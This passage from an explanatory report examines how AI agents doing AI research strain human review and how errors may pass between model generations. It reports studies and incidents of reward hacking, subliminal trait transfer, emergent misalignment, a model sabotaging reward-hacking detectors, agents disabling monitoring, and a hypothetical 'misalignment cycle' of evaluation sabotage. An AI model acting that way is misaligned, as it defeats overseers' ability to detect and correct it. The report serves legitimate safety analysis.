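| What decides the score | A researcher's preference | The measured result |
| Feedback along the way | None | A score after each successful experiment |
| Size | 92 pairs | 8 tasks |
| Human comparison | Other researchers, about 77% | The best expert attempt at each task |
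| Best model | 60% | 2.3 times as efficient as the expert |

These results are compatible, because a model in TasteVal can try an idea and drop it if the score falls. It needs good guesses, but it doesn't have to know in advance which one is right. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. That drop is not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts were never tested on the harder version, but it is in the expected direction. TasteVal also doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving.

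Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check how much the score varied by chance. This was one of the study's smaller findings, but it may matter most for a reviewer. Two training runs with the same recipe give slightly different scores because each starts from different random numbers. If such runs typically differ by two points, a one-point improvement probably means nothing. The strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any smaller gain. A model that rarely does this could plan research efficiently and still approve an improvement that was due to chance.

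Models are getting better at predicting the results of experiments, which could help with review. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models a description of an experiment and the scores from earlier ones, then asked them to predict the new score. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing that the last score will repeat and the best accuracy that random variation allows. A reviewing model could use such predictions to pick out surprising results for a person to examine.

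Other studies disagree about which part of research judgement models lack. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave models the research literature up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The models came closer to those papers in their choice of direction and fell short mainly on concrete approaches. The two studies cover different fields, and only the second compares models with a whole research community rather than a single scholar.

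In *IdeaTaste*, experts compared proposals without knowing who had written them. The models' proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A reviewer, human or AI, who is swayed by how well a proposal reads will therefore tend to overrate the models' ideas.

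## Do people keep the skill and judgement that review needs?

Automated reviewers miss some faults, so companies still need people who can find them. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation makes such people scarcer. It leaves people only the hardest cases, while taking away the routine ones they would have learned from. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). They argue that as agents become more capable, the people overseeing them lose skill and awareness of what is going on, and are least prepared to step in when it matters most.

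Suppose a company's training runs crash ten times a week and five engineers share the repairs, so each handles about two a week. If agents take over nine of the ten crashes, each engineer handles about one every five weeks, and it will be one that an agent could not fix.

An experienced engineer in this position may get worse at repairing crashes, and a newcomer may never learn how. The evidence about newcomers is much stronger.

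### Learning a new library with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how well developers learn an unfamiliar tool when AI helps them use it. They recruited 52 developers who wrote Python every week and had tried AI coding assistants, but had never used Trio. Trio is a library (a collection of ready-made code) for Python programs that do several things at once, such as running a timer while waiting for data.

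The researchers randomly gave half the developers an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution on request. Everyone had instructions and web search. The developers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio as fast as they could, and then took a 14-question quiz without AI. They had to explain concepts, read code and find errors. Shen and Tamkin left out questions about writing code so that syntax errors, which are easy to fix with AI or a web search, would affect scores less.

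Out of 27 points, the developers who had the assistant scored 4.15 fewer on average. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. They also report the effect as Cohen's d, which expresses a difference relative to how much individual scores vary:

d = (average without AI − average with AI) / standard deviation of the scores

Here d was 0.74. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average developer without AI would score higher than about 77% of those who had it. With so few participants, the true value of d could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3.

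The assistant didn't make developers significantly faster on average, but it helped them finish. Everyone who had it completed both programs, while four of the 26 developers without it ran out of time on the second.

The gap in scores was largest on the debugging questions. Developers without AI ran into a median of three errors while programming, compared with one for those with AI, and some of these errors were instructive. For example, Trio raises an error if a developer calls a function and passes it the result, because Trio needs to call the function itself. Fixing this requires some understanding of how Trio runs a program, which developers don't have to acquire if their assistant gets the code right first time. This is consistent with Bainbridge's argument. The researchers had not planned this breakdown, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

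Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant, and found six patterns.

| How developers used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it to find and fix errors, again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Handed over all the coding | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
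| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The developers in the last row delegated almost as much of the coding as those who handed over everything, but they took four and a half minutes longer and scored more than twice as high. A company could reasonably ask its engineers to work this way. But only two developers in the study worked this way, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked questions may have been more curious or more able. Retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to the scores.

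The experiment covered about an hour of learning, and the participants had no need to use Trio again. The instruction to work fast may also have discouraged questions they would normally ask. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a larger effect than a chat assistant because agents require even less thought from the user. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Most importantly, the quiz measured what people learned about a new tool. More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, and the study doesn't show that AI made them forget anything they already knew.

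### When AI helps people learn

Other trials have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several of them. In one, by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. In an earlier trial by Fan and colleagues, ChatGPT improved people's essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned. In a set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI improved people's performance while they had it, but lowered their performance by about 0.42 standard deviations once they no longer had it.

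These results conflict less than they seem to, because in several of the trials the outcome varied with what people asked the AI for. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the gains were concentrated among participants who asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains when they could no longer use it. In the trials with 1,222 participants, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Participants chose how to use the AI, as they did in Shen and Tamkin's study, so the way they used it may not have caused the difference. Still, AI that explains things probably harms learning less than AI that only supplies answers, and it may help.

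Employees in a hurry may not ask for explanations. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, the researchers warned participants more explicitly, and about 25% still used it. These were paid online participants, who had less reason to follow the rules than employees do, but their behaviour suggests that a company can't rely on instructions alone to make people practise.

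*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer cohorts of learners practise in a style consistent with AI assistance, and that neither differences in skill nor changed habits among established users explain this shift. The study doesn't establish that AI caused it.

### What staff at the labs have noticed

Most of the people who review agents' work at AI companies are experienced, and the evidence about them is largely self-reported. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Some worried about a "paradox of supervision", in which relying on Claude may erode the coding skills people need to supervise it. One said they worried more about losing the ability to use AI safely than about losing the ability to do the work unaided.

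More people used Claude daily for debugging (55%) than for any other task. Debugging is also the skill on which the developers with AI fell furthest behind in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. One engineer explained that people who debugged a hard problem themselves used to read documents and code that turned out to be irrelevant to the fault, and so learned how the whole system worked. Claude goes directly to the fault, so the engineer learns less about the rest of the system.

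Reviewers sometimes need that wider knowledge. A security engineer described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind of thing a talented junior engineer might propose. Someone without experience would have had trouble seeing the problem. Another senior engineer said they mostly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like, which they had learned from years of programming "the hard way".

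Others at Anthropic were unconcerned. One engineer admitted to losing skills but expected to recover them if necessary. Another had lost only minor ones, such as making charts, and a third said that AI had sped up their learning by letting them test more ideas. These people may well be right about themselves, but it is hard to judge one's own skill when one seldom has to use it. Self-reports still have some value. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, developers who worked without AI said they had learned more, and they also scored higher on the quiz.

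The survey's answers were not anonymous, people with strong opinions were probably more likely to respond, and nobody tested the respondents' skills. The survey is also old for this field. More than half of the respondents said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, but a year later Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. The staff who worried about losing practice in 2025 were probably getting far more practice than their colleagues do now.

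### Newcomers with fewer questions for their colleagues

Junior engineers traditionally learned much of their job by asking senior ones. In Anthropic's 2025 study, one employee estimated that 80–90% of their questions now went to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came to them with questions less often, but said they "definitely get their questions answered more effectively and learn faster". About half of interviewees said collaboration within their team had not changed.

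The decline of help sessions at OpenAI, described earlier, fits this pattern. OpenAI says that, as far as it knows, the questions people stopped asking in its main support channel did not move to another channel run by people. It takes the decline as a sign that agents are good at troubleshooting, which may be true, but it does not report any measure of whether the researchers who stopped asking people for help now understand their experiments better or worse.

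Asking AI agents instead of colleagues probably both helps and hurts newcomers. They no longer wait a day for an answer or avoid asking because the question seems stupid, but they lose a colleague's informal check on their work. An agent that knew enough about the project could provide that check too. But senior engineers also learned from these conversations what a newcomer did and didn't understand, and an agent is less likely to replace that. A manager deciding whether someone is ready to review important changes now has less evidence.

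Technical staff at Anthropic increased their time in meetings by 16% over a year, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's October employment study. Anthropic attributes the increase to the importance of trust and accountability between people. Meetings about who is responsible for a project may be useful, but they don't teach newcomers much about debugging.

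### Fewer newcomers

Companies also seem to need fewer juniors. Wilmers and colleagues, in that October study, report that junior positions have made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring as agents do more of the work. The figures here come from 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, another Chinese summary. Between early 2025 and 2026, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires, and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff. In an April 2026 survey, about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said they had hired fewer people because of AI. The change was especially sharp for performance engineers, who make code run faster, which Claude had become extremely good at.

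Anthropic tripled in size over the past year, so it may well employ more juniors than before. Each junior also has more potential teachers. There are now about 6.1 technical employees above junior level for every junior, up from about 3.8 in early 2025. If these colleagues make time for them, today's juniors could learn more from people than their predecessors did.

The difficulty comes later, when the company needs people with ten years' experience and few were trained as juniors. Anthropic can hire experienced engineers as long as other companies train them. But every company has the same reason to skip the training, because a junior's mistakes hurt the company that trains them, and a competitor may hire them once they are skilled.

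Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers at Anthropic increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise. This makes sense if agents do the implementation, but it assumes that people can have good judgement about work they have never done. At least for the senior engineers in the 2025 study, judgement came from doing the work, by their own account. A company that hires for judgement today relies on practice that people got before agents existed.

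### Trusting the agent's answer

Skilled reviewers can miss errors too, if they stop looking for them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In anchoring, a related problem, people see the system's answer before forming their own and then stay close to it. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that keeping a person in the loop doesn't guarantee meaningful control if the job becomes "a rapid endorsement of a machine-generated option".

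Mitchell and colleagues describe how users stop reading an agent's requests for permission closely because the agent keeps asking and nearly all of its requests are harmless. Experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts are usually sensible, but neither would have caught the flaw in the data filter that let exam answers into the training text.

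People who help to shape an agent may come to trust it too much. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), people helped to build agents that were supposed to answer questions as they would. Most of them thought their agent matched them considerably better than an independent check found. During the design interview, they had either seen good answers or refined the agent until it gave better ones, and nothing in the process showed them where it would fail. The agents were most accurate on questions where their owner agreed with most people, and an agent can get those right without much information about its owner.

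Writing a research plan with an agent is a different task, but it could mislead people in the same way. If a lead corrects an agent three times and then gets a good result, this shows only that the agent can do that piece of work after three corrections. The lead could easily conclude that the agent now understands what they want, and check the next piece less carefully.

Reviewers also have to want to find errors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists sustained motivation as a requirement for effective oversight, along with understanding the system and being able to control it. Reading agents' output all day is dull, and an engineer who needs the new filter for a deadline has little reason to look for problems with it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that the person who approves work should not benefit from the approval. They also recommend removing targets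 that reward volume, such as the target of doubling pull requests that He and colleagues studied.

They go further and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", by which they mean that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. They add that this can make the agents worse too. If a company trains its models on what users approve, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the models will learn to write smooth summaries that discourage close reading.

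Some parts of this argument are better supported than others. Automation bias is a familiar finding in research on older systems, and Shen and Tamkin's experiment shows that people can learn less when AI helps. The claim that experienced developers lose their skills by supervising agents relies more on self-reports and on analogies with other kinds of automation. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who used AI to write essays, but this does not show that an engineer can no longer find a bug. To test the claim, someone would have to give the same engineers debugging tests without AI at intervals over several years and compare those who delegated a lot with those who delegated little.

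### How much does a reviewer need to understand?

If people's understanding declines far enough, their approval may become a formality. Bodkin and colleagues write that approving AI-written output without comprehension is "meaningless". Chan and colleagues use a definition of oversight that implies the same. Pistillo and colleagues quote a warning from OpenAI that careless automation could leave people "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand".

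The minimum a reviewer must know depends on the work. Mathematicians can rely on the Riemann proof without following it, and a lead can approve a data filter without knowing how it scores each page. But to see why a new exam is needed, the lead has to know that exam answers circulate on the web and that a model trained on them will get a misleadingly high score.

A reviewer needs to know how a result could be wrong more than they need to know every step that produced it. They also need a way to check the result that doesn't depend on the agent's own account. A reviewer who knows three of the five usual ways an experiment can mislead will catch some bad results and miss others, so oversight probably weakens gradually rather than all at once.

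One danger of a gradual decline in reviewers' skill and judgement is that little in the company's records would reveal it, because reviewers would still approve most changes and occasionally reject one. Directly testing whether staff understand the work would be more informative.

### Supervision as a new skill

Some engineers deny that they are losing anything important. One at Anthropic objected that people who worry about getting rusty assume coding will someday go back to how it was, which the engineer did not expect. Others compared the change to the move to higher-level programming languages. One pointed out that most programmers no longer understand well how a computer handles its memory, yet they build more ambitious software than their predecessors did. A colleague advised aspiring engineers to get good at having AI write code and to concentrate on higher-level concepts.

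On this view, supervising agents is a skill people learn by doing it. Anthropic's engineers had already learned to delegate tasks whose results they could easily check and to keep design problems for themselves, which is useful knowledge that people don't get from writing code alone.

Judgement can also wear off. One engineer compared using Claude to using Google Maps, which they used at first only for unfamiliar routes, then for the last mile of familiar ones, and now for the daily commute. If the app suggests a different route, the engineer takes it and trusts that the app considered all the options. Drivers notice a bad route when they arrive late, but a researcher who follows a bad suggestion may get a believable number and trust the agent more as a result.

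Models can also help people understand work they didn't do. In the 2025 survey, 42% of respondents used Claude every day to understand existing code, and nearly half of the security team's use of Claude Code was for this purpose. Many of these people were probably reading code they would otherwise have ignored or misunderstood. The trials in which people learned from explanations and Rubinstein's AI-assisted guide to the Riemann proof are also evidence that models can aid understanding.

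Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations are necessary but don't think they are enough. An explanation can be wrong, and a fluent one can make people trust a bad result more. They also reject the argument that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to authorise along the way. This reply is convincing when someone approves an agent's actions in real time. It applies less to a research lead who finds a report in the morning and can take the time needed to question it, if the company allows it.

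The disagreement is partly about whether people can learn to supervise work without first learning to do it. Shen and Tamkin's results give some reason for doubt, since the developers who only delegated did badly at finding errors. But the two who questioned the assistant about its code did very well without having written it. The quiz also didn't test people on reviewing an agent's work. A better test would have one group learn by doing the work by hand and another by supervising agents, for the same number of hours, and then have both look for mistakes in the same experiments.

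In the meantime, companies could deliberately preserve some practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that they write down their own view before seeing the agent's. In the filter example, the research lead might spend ten minutes listing what could make a higher exam score misleading before opening the report. That list could well include leaked answers.

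Some engineers at Anthropic already choose to practise working without AI. One occasionally does a task by hand to stay sharp, even when Claude could certainly do it. Making this a rule would take more time. If engineers had to debug without AI for one day a fortnight, each would spend a tenth of their working time on it and have more agents to answer on the other nine days.

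## Can errors build up from one generation of models to the next?

A mistake that reviewers miss in one model can also affect later models, because AI companies use each model to help build the next. AISI points out that the more of this work AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the one after it.

The data filter described earlier let exam answers into the training text, which inflated the new model's score. If an agent later designs a filter that happens to remove those answers, a model trained with it will score lower, and the company will probably reject the better filter because it seems to make the model worse. The original mistake could therefore survive for several generations.

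### How a model affects its successor

An older model can pass on a mistake through several kinds of work.

| What the older model does | How its mistake could affect the newer model |
|---|---|
| Writes or filters training data | The newer model picks up false claims or odd habits from the text |
| Builds training tasks | A task with a loophole rewards the newer model for using it |
| Grades answers | The newer model learns to give the answers that the grader wrongly prefers |
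| Writes training code | A bug changes what the newer model learns, in every run that uses the code |
| Runs and summarises evaluations | Staff don't hear about a fault and release the model with it |

System cards from 2026 show that companies already use some of these routes. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 as evidence that models generate and filter pretraining data. They cite the same two cards, and the card for Claude Mythos Preview, as evidence that models create tests for other models and summarise and analyse the results. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic acknowledges that it used Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for that model's own evaluations. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's commentary on the card, most of the card is Claude evaluating Claude.

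Other publications describe the remaining routes. Models write most of Anthropic's merged code, which presumably includes training code. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that language models at OpenAI read transcripts and produce scores that influence a model's reward during training. Public evidence is most limited for training tasks, since the sources that Pistillo and colleagues cite describe environments for testing models rather than training them. None of these documents shows how much of a new model's training came from its predecessor.

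### A simple model of inherited defects

Whether mistakes build up depends on how fast they multiply and how many of them the company catches. The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers:

undetected defects in the next generation = (1 − c) × (r × undetected defects now + e)

Here c is the share of defects that the company catches, r is the number of defects that each existing defect causes in the next generation, and e is the number of new defects from other causes. For example, a biased grader that causes three bad habits in the next model has an r of 3.

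Suppose r is 1.5, each generation brings 100 new defects, and the company starts with none.

| Share caught | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 153 | 189 | 199 | 200 |
| 40% | 60 | 246 | 391 | 527 | 600 |
| 30% | 70 | 387 | 880 | 2,315 | No limit |

If the company catches half the defects, each existing defect leaves an average of 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 undetected successors, and the total settles at 2e, or 200. If the company catches only 30%, each leaves an average of 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05, so the total grows by at least 5% every generation.

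In general, the total settles when (1 − c) × r is less than 1, at a level of:

(1 − c) × e / (1 − (1 − c) × r)

With r at 1.5, the company therefore has to catch more than a third of all defects. Just above that threshold, small improvements greatly reduce the long-run total, which falls from 600 to 200 if the company catches 50% instead of 40%. But the three cases look similar after one generation, so a company that didn't know its own catch rate could hardly tell which one it was in.

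If r is below 1, the total number of defects levels off even if the company catches none of them. With r at 0.5, for example, the total would level off at 2e. Much of the disagreement about compounding errors is therefore about whether r is above 1, and nobody has measured r.

The model leaves out a lot. It counts a harmless verbal habit and a disabled safety check as one defect each. It assumes that the company is equally likely to catch every defect, but those that survive several rounds of review are probably the hardest to find, especially if the author and reviewer tend to make the same errors. It also keeps c fixed, although a defect in a grader or a monitor could lower it and better tools could raise it.

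*Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, presents a fuller model whose central equation has almost the same form. It divides the AI labour that goes into building new AI into cooperative and uncooperative shares. Uncooperative work is work that a mature later audit would flag and that tends to produce successors with the same problem. Some of it arises by accident from the work of people and cooperative AI (corresponding to e), and some comes from existing uncooperative work (r). Developers intercept the part they have learned to detect and fix. That part changes over time, because uncooperative AI gets better at avoiding detection and new kinds of automation need new kinds of monitoring.

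In EleutherAI's central estimate, the share of uncooperative work starts at 5% and settles at about 25%. The group treats anything above 10% as high risk. The share would settle just below 10% if there were half as many accidents, if uncooperative work reproduced about 30% less effectively than cooperative work, or if detection and repair worked three to six times better.

The 25% figure is a poor forecast, as EleutherAI largely accepts. Several important inputs rest on weak evidence, and the model assumes that all AI misbehaviour can reproduce itself, which the group says is untrue today. If only a fraction can, the uncooperative share stays small. A more useful result is that plausible inputs lead to both good and bad outcomes. For every good path, there is a bad one that looks almost the same to people who see only the misbehaviour they detect.

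### Training on a model's output

The best-known danger of training models on other models' output is model collapse, in which each generation loses some of the variety in the original data, starting with rare things. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) described it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. If one page in a million describes an unusual disease, the disease may never appear in a model's output, and a successor trained only on that output will have no information about it.

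A bell curve shows how this works. Suppose someone draws 100 numbers from the curve, uses them to estimate its mean and variance (a measure of spread), draws 100 new numbers from the estimated curve, and keeps repeating the process. With the standard maximum-likelihood estimate from n numbers, the average variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each generation. With 100 numbers, the loss is only 1% a generation, but after 100 generations the average variance is about 37% of the original.

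The researchers found a similar decline in a small language model. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, the model answered a prompt about medieval architecture by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original articles in each generation's training data, the model got only slightly worse.

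Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that companies can avoid collapse by adding model output to the real data instead of replacing it. They proved this for linear regression, a simple method that fits a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. If each generation's output replaces the previous data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the error after n generations is proportional to:

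1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below about 1.64 times its first-generation value no matter how many generations follow. The paper's experiments with models of text, images and molecules showed the same contrast.

Collapse of the kind that produced the jackrabbits seems unlikely, since companies have no reason to throw away their human-written text. But keeping that text mainly protects against lost variety. If a model writes a million worked solutions that all skip the same check, its successor may learn to skip the check too, even though the company has kept the original text.

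### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A company could try to remove such habits by inspecting the data. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found cases where inspection doesn't help. The researchers told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else and trained a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

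Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student this way. The researchers made a teacher model misaligned, had it write number sequences, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the filtered sequences still gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of neutral questions, while the original model gave none.

The effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same network, or a very similar one. Cloud and colleagues proved that if they do, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, even when the output is unrelated to the trait. The numbers contain traces of the teacher's parameters rather than a hidden message, so a student that starts with different parameters learns nothing about owls from them.

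This condition limits the risk to successors. A company largely avoids subliminal learning if it pretrains a new network from scratch, even if the old model wrote some of the data, but not if it makes several releases from one pretrained network. For those releases, the defect model's c could be close to zero for some traits, because neither people nor models can find those traits by reading the data. The company could still notice such a trait by testing the student, if someone thinks to test for it.

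### A narrow fault with broad effects

Training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can produce others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

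In a control experiment, the researchers used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the users asked for it to teach a class on computer security. The model trained on this version didn't become broadly misaligned. The original model seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code as well as from the code itself.

In the defect model, r can therefore be much larger than 1 for some defects. If an older model writes training examples with one consistent fault, the newer model could develop several faults in areas that nobody had connected with those examples. Companies can't rely on screening alone to prevent this, because harmful training data can pass it.

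*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in conditions closer to a company's real training. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks and trained it on real tasks that allowed such cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, it became misaligned in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. A training task with a loophole could therefore produce a model that makes later loopholes harder to find, which would both raise r and lower c.

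Both studies created the fault on purpose, and developers have ways to reverse or prevent the damage. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a few hundred good examples were enough to realign an affected model. MacDiarmid and colleagues largely prevented the wider misalignment by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks. These remedies work well once a developer knows about the problem.

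### Errors that affected several released models

Companies have disclosed training errors that lasted through more than one release. One made OpenAI's models talk about goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to training for "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. The training accidentally gave high rewards to metaphors about creatures. Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, almost 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

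The habit also appeared in responses without that personality. OpenAI explains that a reward given in one setting can change behaviour in others, and that later training can strengthen a habit if it reuses the model's own answers as examples. Early tests of GPT-5.5 in Codex showed the same habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the faulty reward.

OpenAI notes that no failed evaluation or sudden change in a training metric pointed to the cause. Employees noticed the mentions of goblins because they were funny, and the mentions were easy to count. A slight tendency to overstate experimental results could spread in the same way, but developers couldn't find it by searching for a keyword.

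Another set of errors affected the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Monitors check this text for signs of bad intentions. If a grader also sees it during training and penalizes any plan to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing down the plan. Companies therefore try to hide the chain of thought from graders.

Anthropic accidentally exposed the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same technical error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* also describes a separate, smaller error near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Redwood Research speculates that several teams were building training tasks in parallel, and that nobody was responsible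 for checking all of them for this mistake.

Redwood Research estimates that noticing the larger error would have taken a few hours. Someone could have read 100 random samples of what the graders received. If 8% of samples included the chain of thought, the chance of seeing none in 100 would have been about one in 4,000. The smaller error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of including one. Random checks can find common errors quickly, but they are likely to miss rare ones. Redwood Research thinks the rare error could still have affected the model because it came so late in training.

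OpenAI made a similar mistake. It built an automated system to look for the problem and found that graders had seen the chain of thought during some of the training of several released models, from GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.5 was unaffected. OpenAI found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less informative, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

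Errors in evaluations can persist too. In several cybersecurity tests, Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model all reached real systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one outside partner built all the evaluations involved. The earliest known incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August. Its first search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed the relevant transcripts.

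The errors in grading and testing affected several models because the companies reused code, training tasks or test environments. That also happens in ordinary software, and one correction can fix it for every later model. The goblin habit is closer to inheritance, since the models' own answers may have helped to spread it. The chain-of-thought errors could also be inherited, because companies sometimes begin a new model's training with reasoning written by an older one. Redwood Research warns that the new model could then partly inherit a habit of leaving things out.

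### The misalignment cycle

So far the errors have been accidents. Pistillo and colleagues describe a more dangerous possibility, a "misalignment cycle", in which a model deliberately passes on its aims:

1. A company unknowingly gives part of its AI research to a misaligned agent.
2. The agent influences the training of the next model so that it is misaligned too, for instance by tampering with data or with the model that supplies rewards.
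3. The agent sabotages evaluations, so the company doesn't notice.
4. The company puts the new, more capable model to work on the model after that.

This scenario is hypothetical, and careless development alone wouldn't bring it about. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) assumes that the company uses the AI system for AI research, that the system is highly capable, and that it is misaligned and inclined to scheme, meaning that it secretly pursues aims its developer doesn't share. Companies already meet the first condition, and their models increasingly meet the second. Whether the models meet the third is much less certain.

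Scheming would also change the calculation in the defect model. Accidental bugs vary in how easy they are to find, but a scheming agent would introduce the kind that reviewers usually miss. A company that caught 90% of accidental bugs might catch far fewer deliberate ones, and it couldn't tell this from its records.

There is some evidence that developers could fail to recognise such an agent. Pistillo and colleagues cite research in which standard alignment evaluations failed to distinguish Anthropic's production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, including one called "Hacker-Opus". They also cite reports of OpenAI's agents launching deployments with monitoring disabled. However, the misaligned behaviour that they say has already occurred consists mainly of attempts to break into outside systems, which don't show that an agent wants to shape its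 successor.

A scheming agent would also need a reliable way to give a new model particular aims, which its developers have not found. It would have to do this secretly, without damaging the model's performance, while many other agents and some people worked on the same training run. Subliminal learning weakens this objection, because a trait can pass to a model built on the same network without anyone knowing how to instil it. The objection is stronger for a successor with a new network.

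Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that, even without deliberate sabotage, the misalignment seen occasionally in today's models could become more common and harder to understand with each generation of models built by other models, until people can no longer control them. It adds that people might fail to build the tools they would need to tell whether this was happening. It also describes a hopeful alternative, in which models are aligned and capable enough to find solutions that people have missed, or wise enough to stop development if they can't find any.

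OpenAI has emphasised the loss of oversight more than inherited faults. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely with aligned models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. He says chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming less reliable because advanced models can manipulate their written reasoning and complete some complex tasks without writing any. Yet he thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is the need for better defences. Kahn calls this circular, since the proposed answer to dangerous AI is more powerful AI. The argument could still be right if each model repairs more faults than it introduces.

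### Why errors might not build up

Training a new model from scratch removes much of what was wrong with the old one, because pretraining starts with random parameters. A fault that existed only in the old parameters can return only through something the company keeps, such as data, code, training tasks or graders. But companies keep most of these, because rebuilding them for every model would be very expensive. EleutherAI expects behaviour to persist for this reason, and in its central estimate, uncooperative work is as able to reproduce itself as cooperative work.

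Outside data can correct errors too. New human writing, customers' complaints and the results of real experiments don't depend on what the old model learned. If a model has learned a wrong fact about a chip, code that relies on that fact will fail on the actual chip. Outside data works best on errors with visible consequences. Users may like a model that slightly overstates its certainty, and their ratings could then strengthen that tendency.

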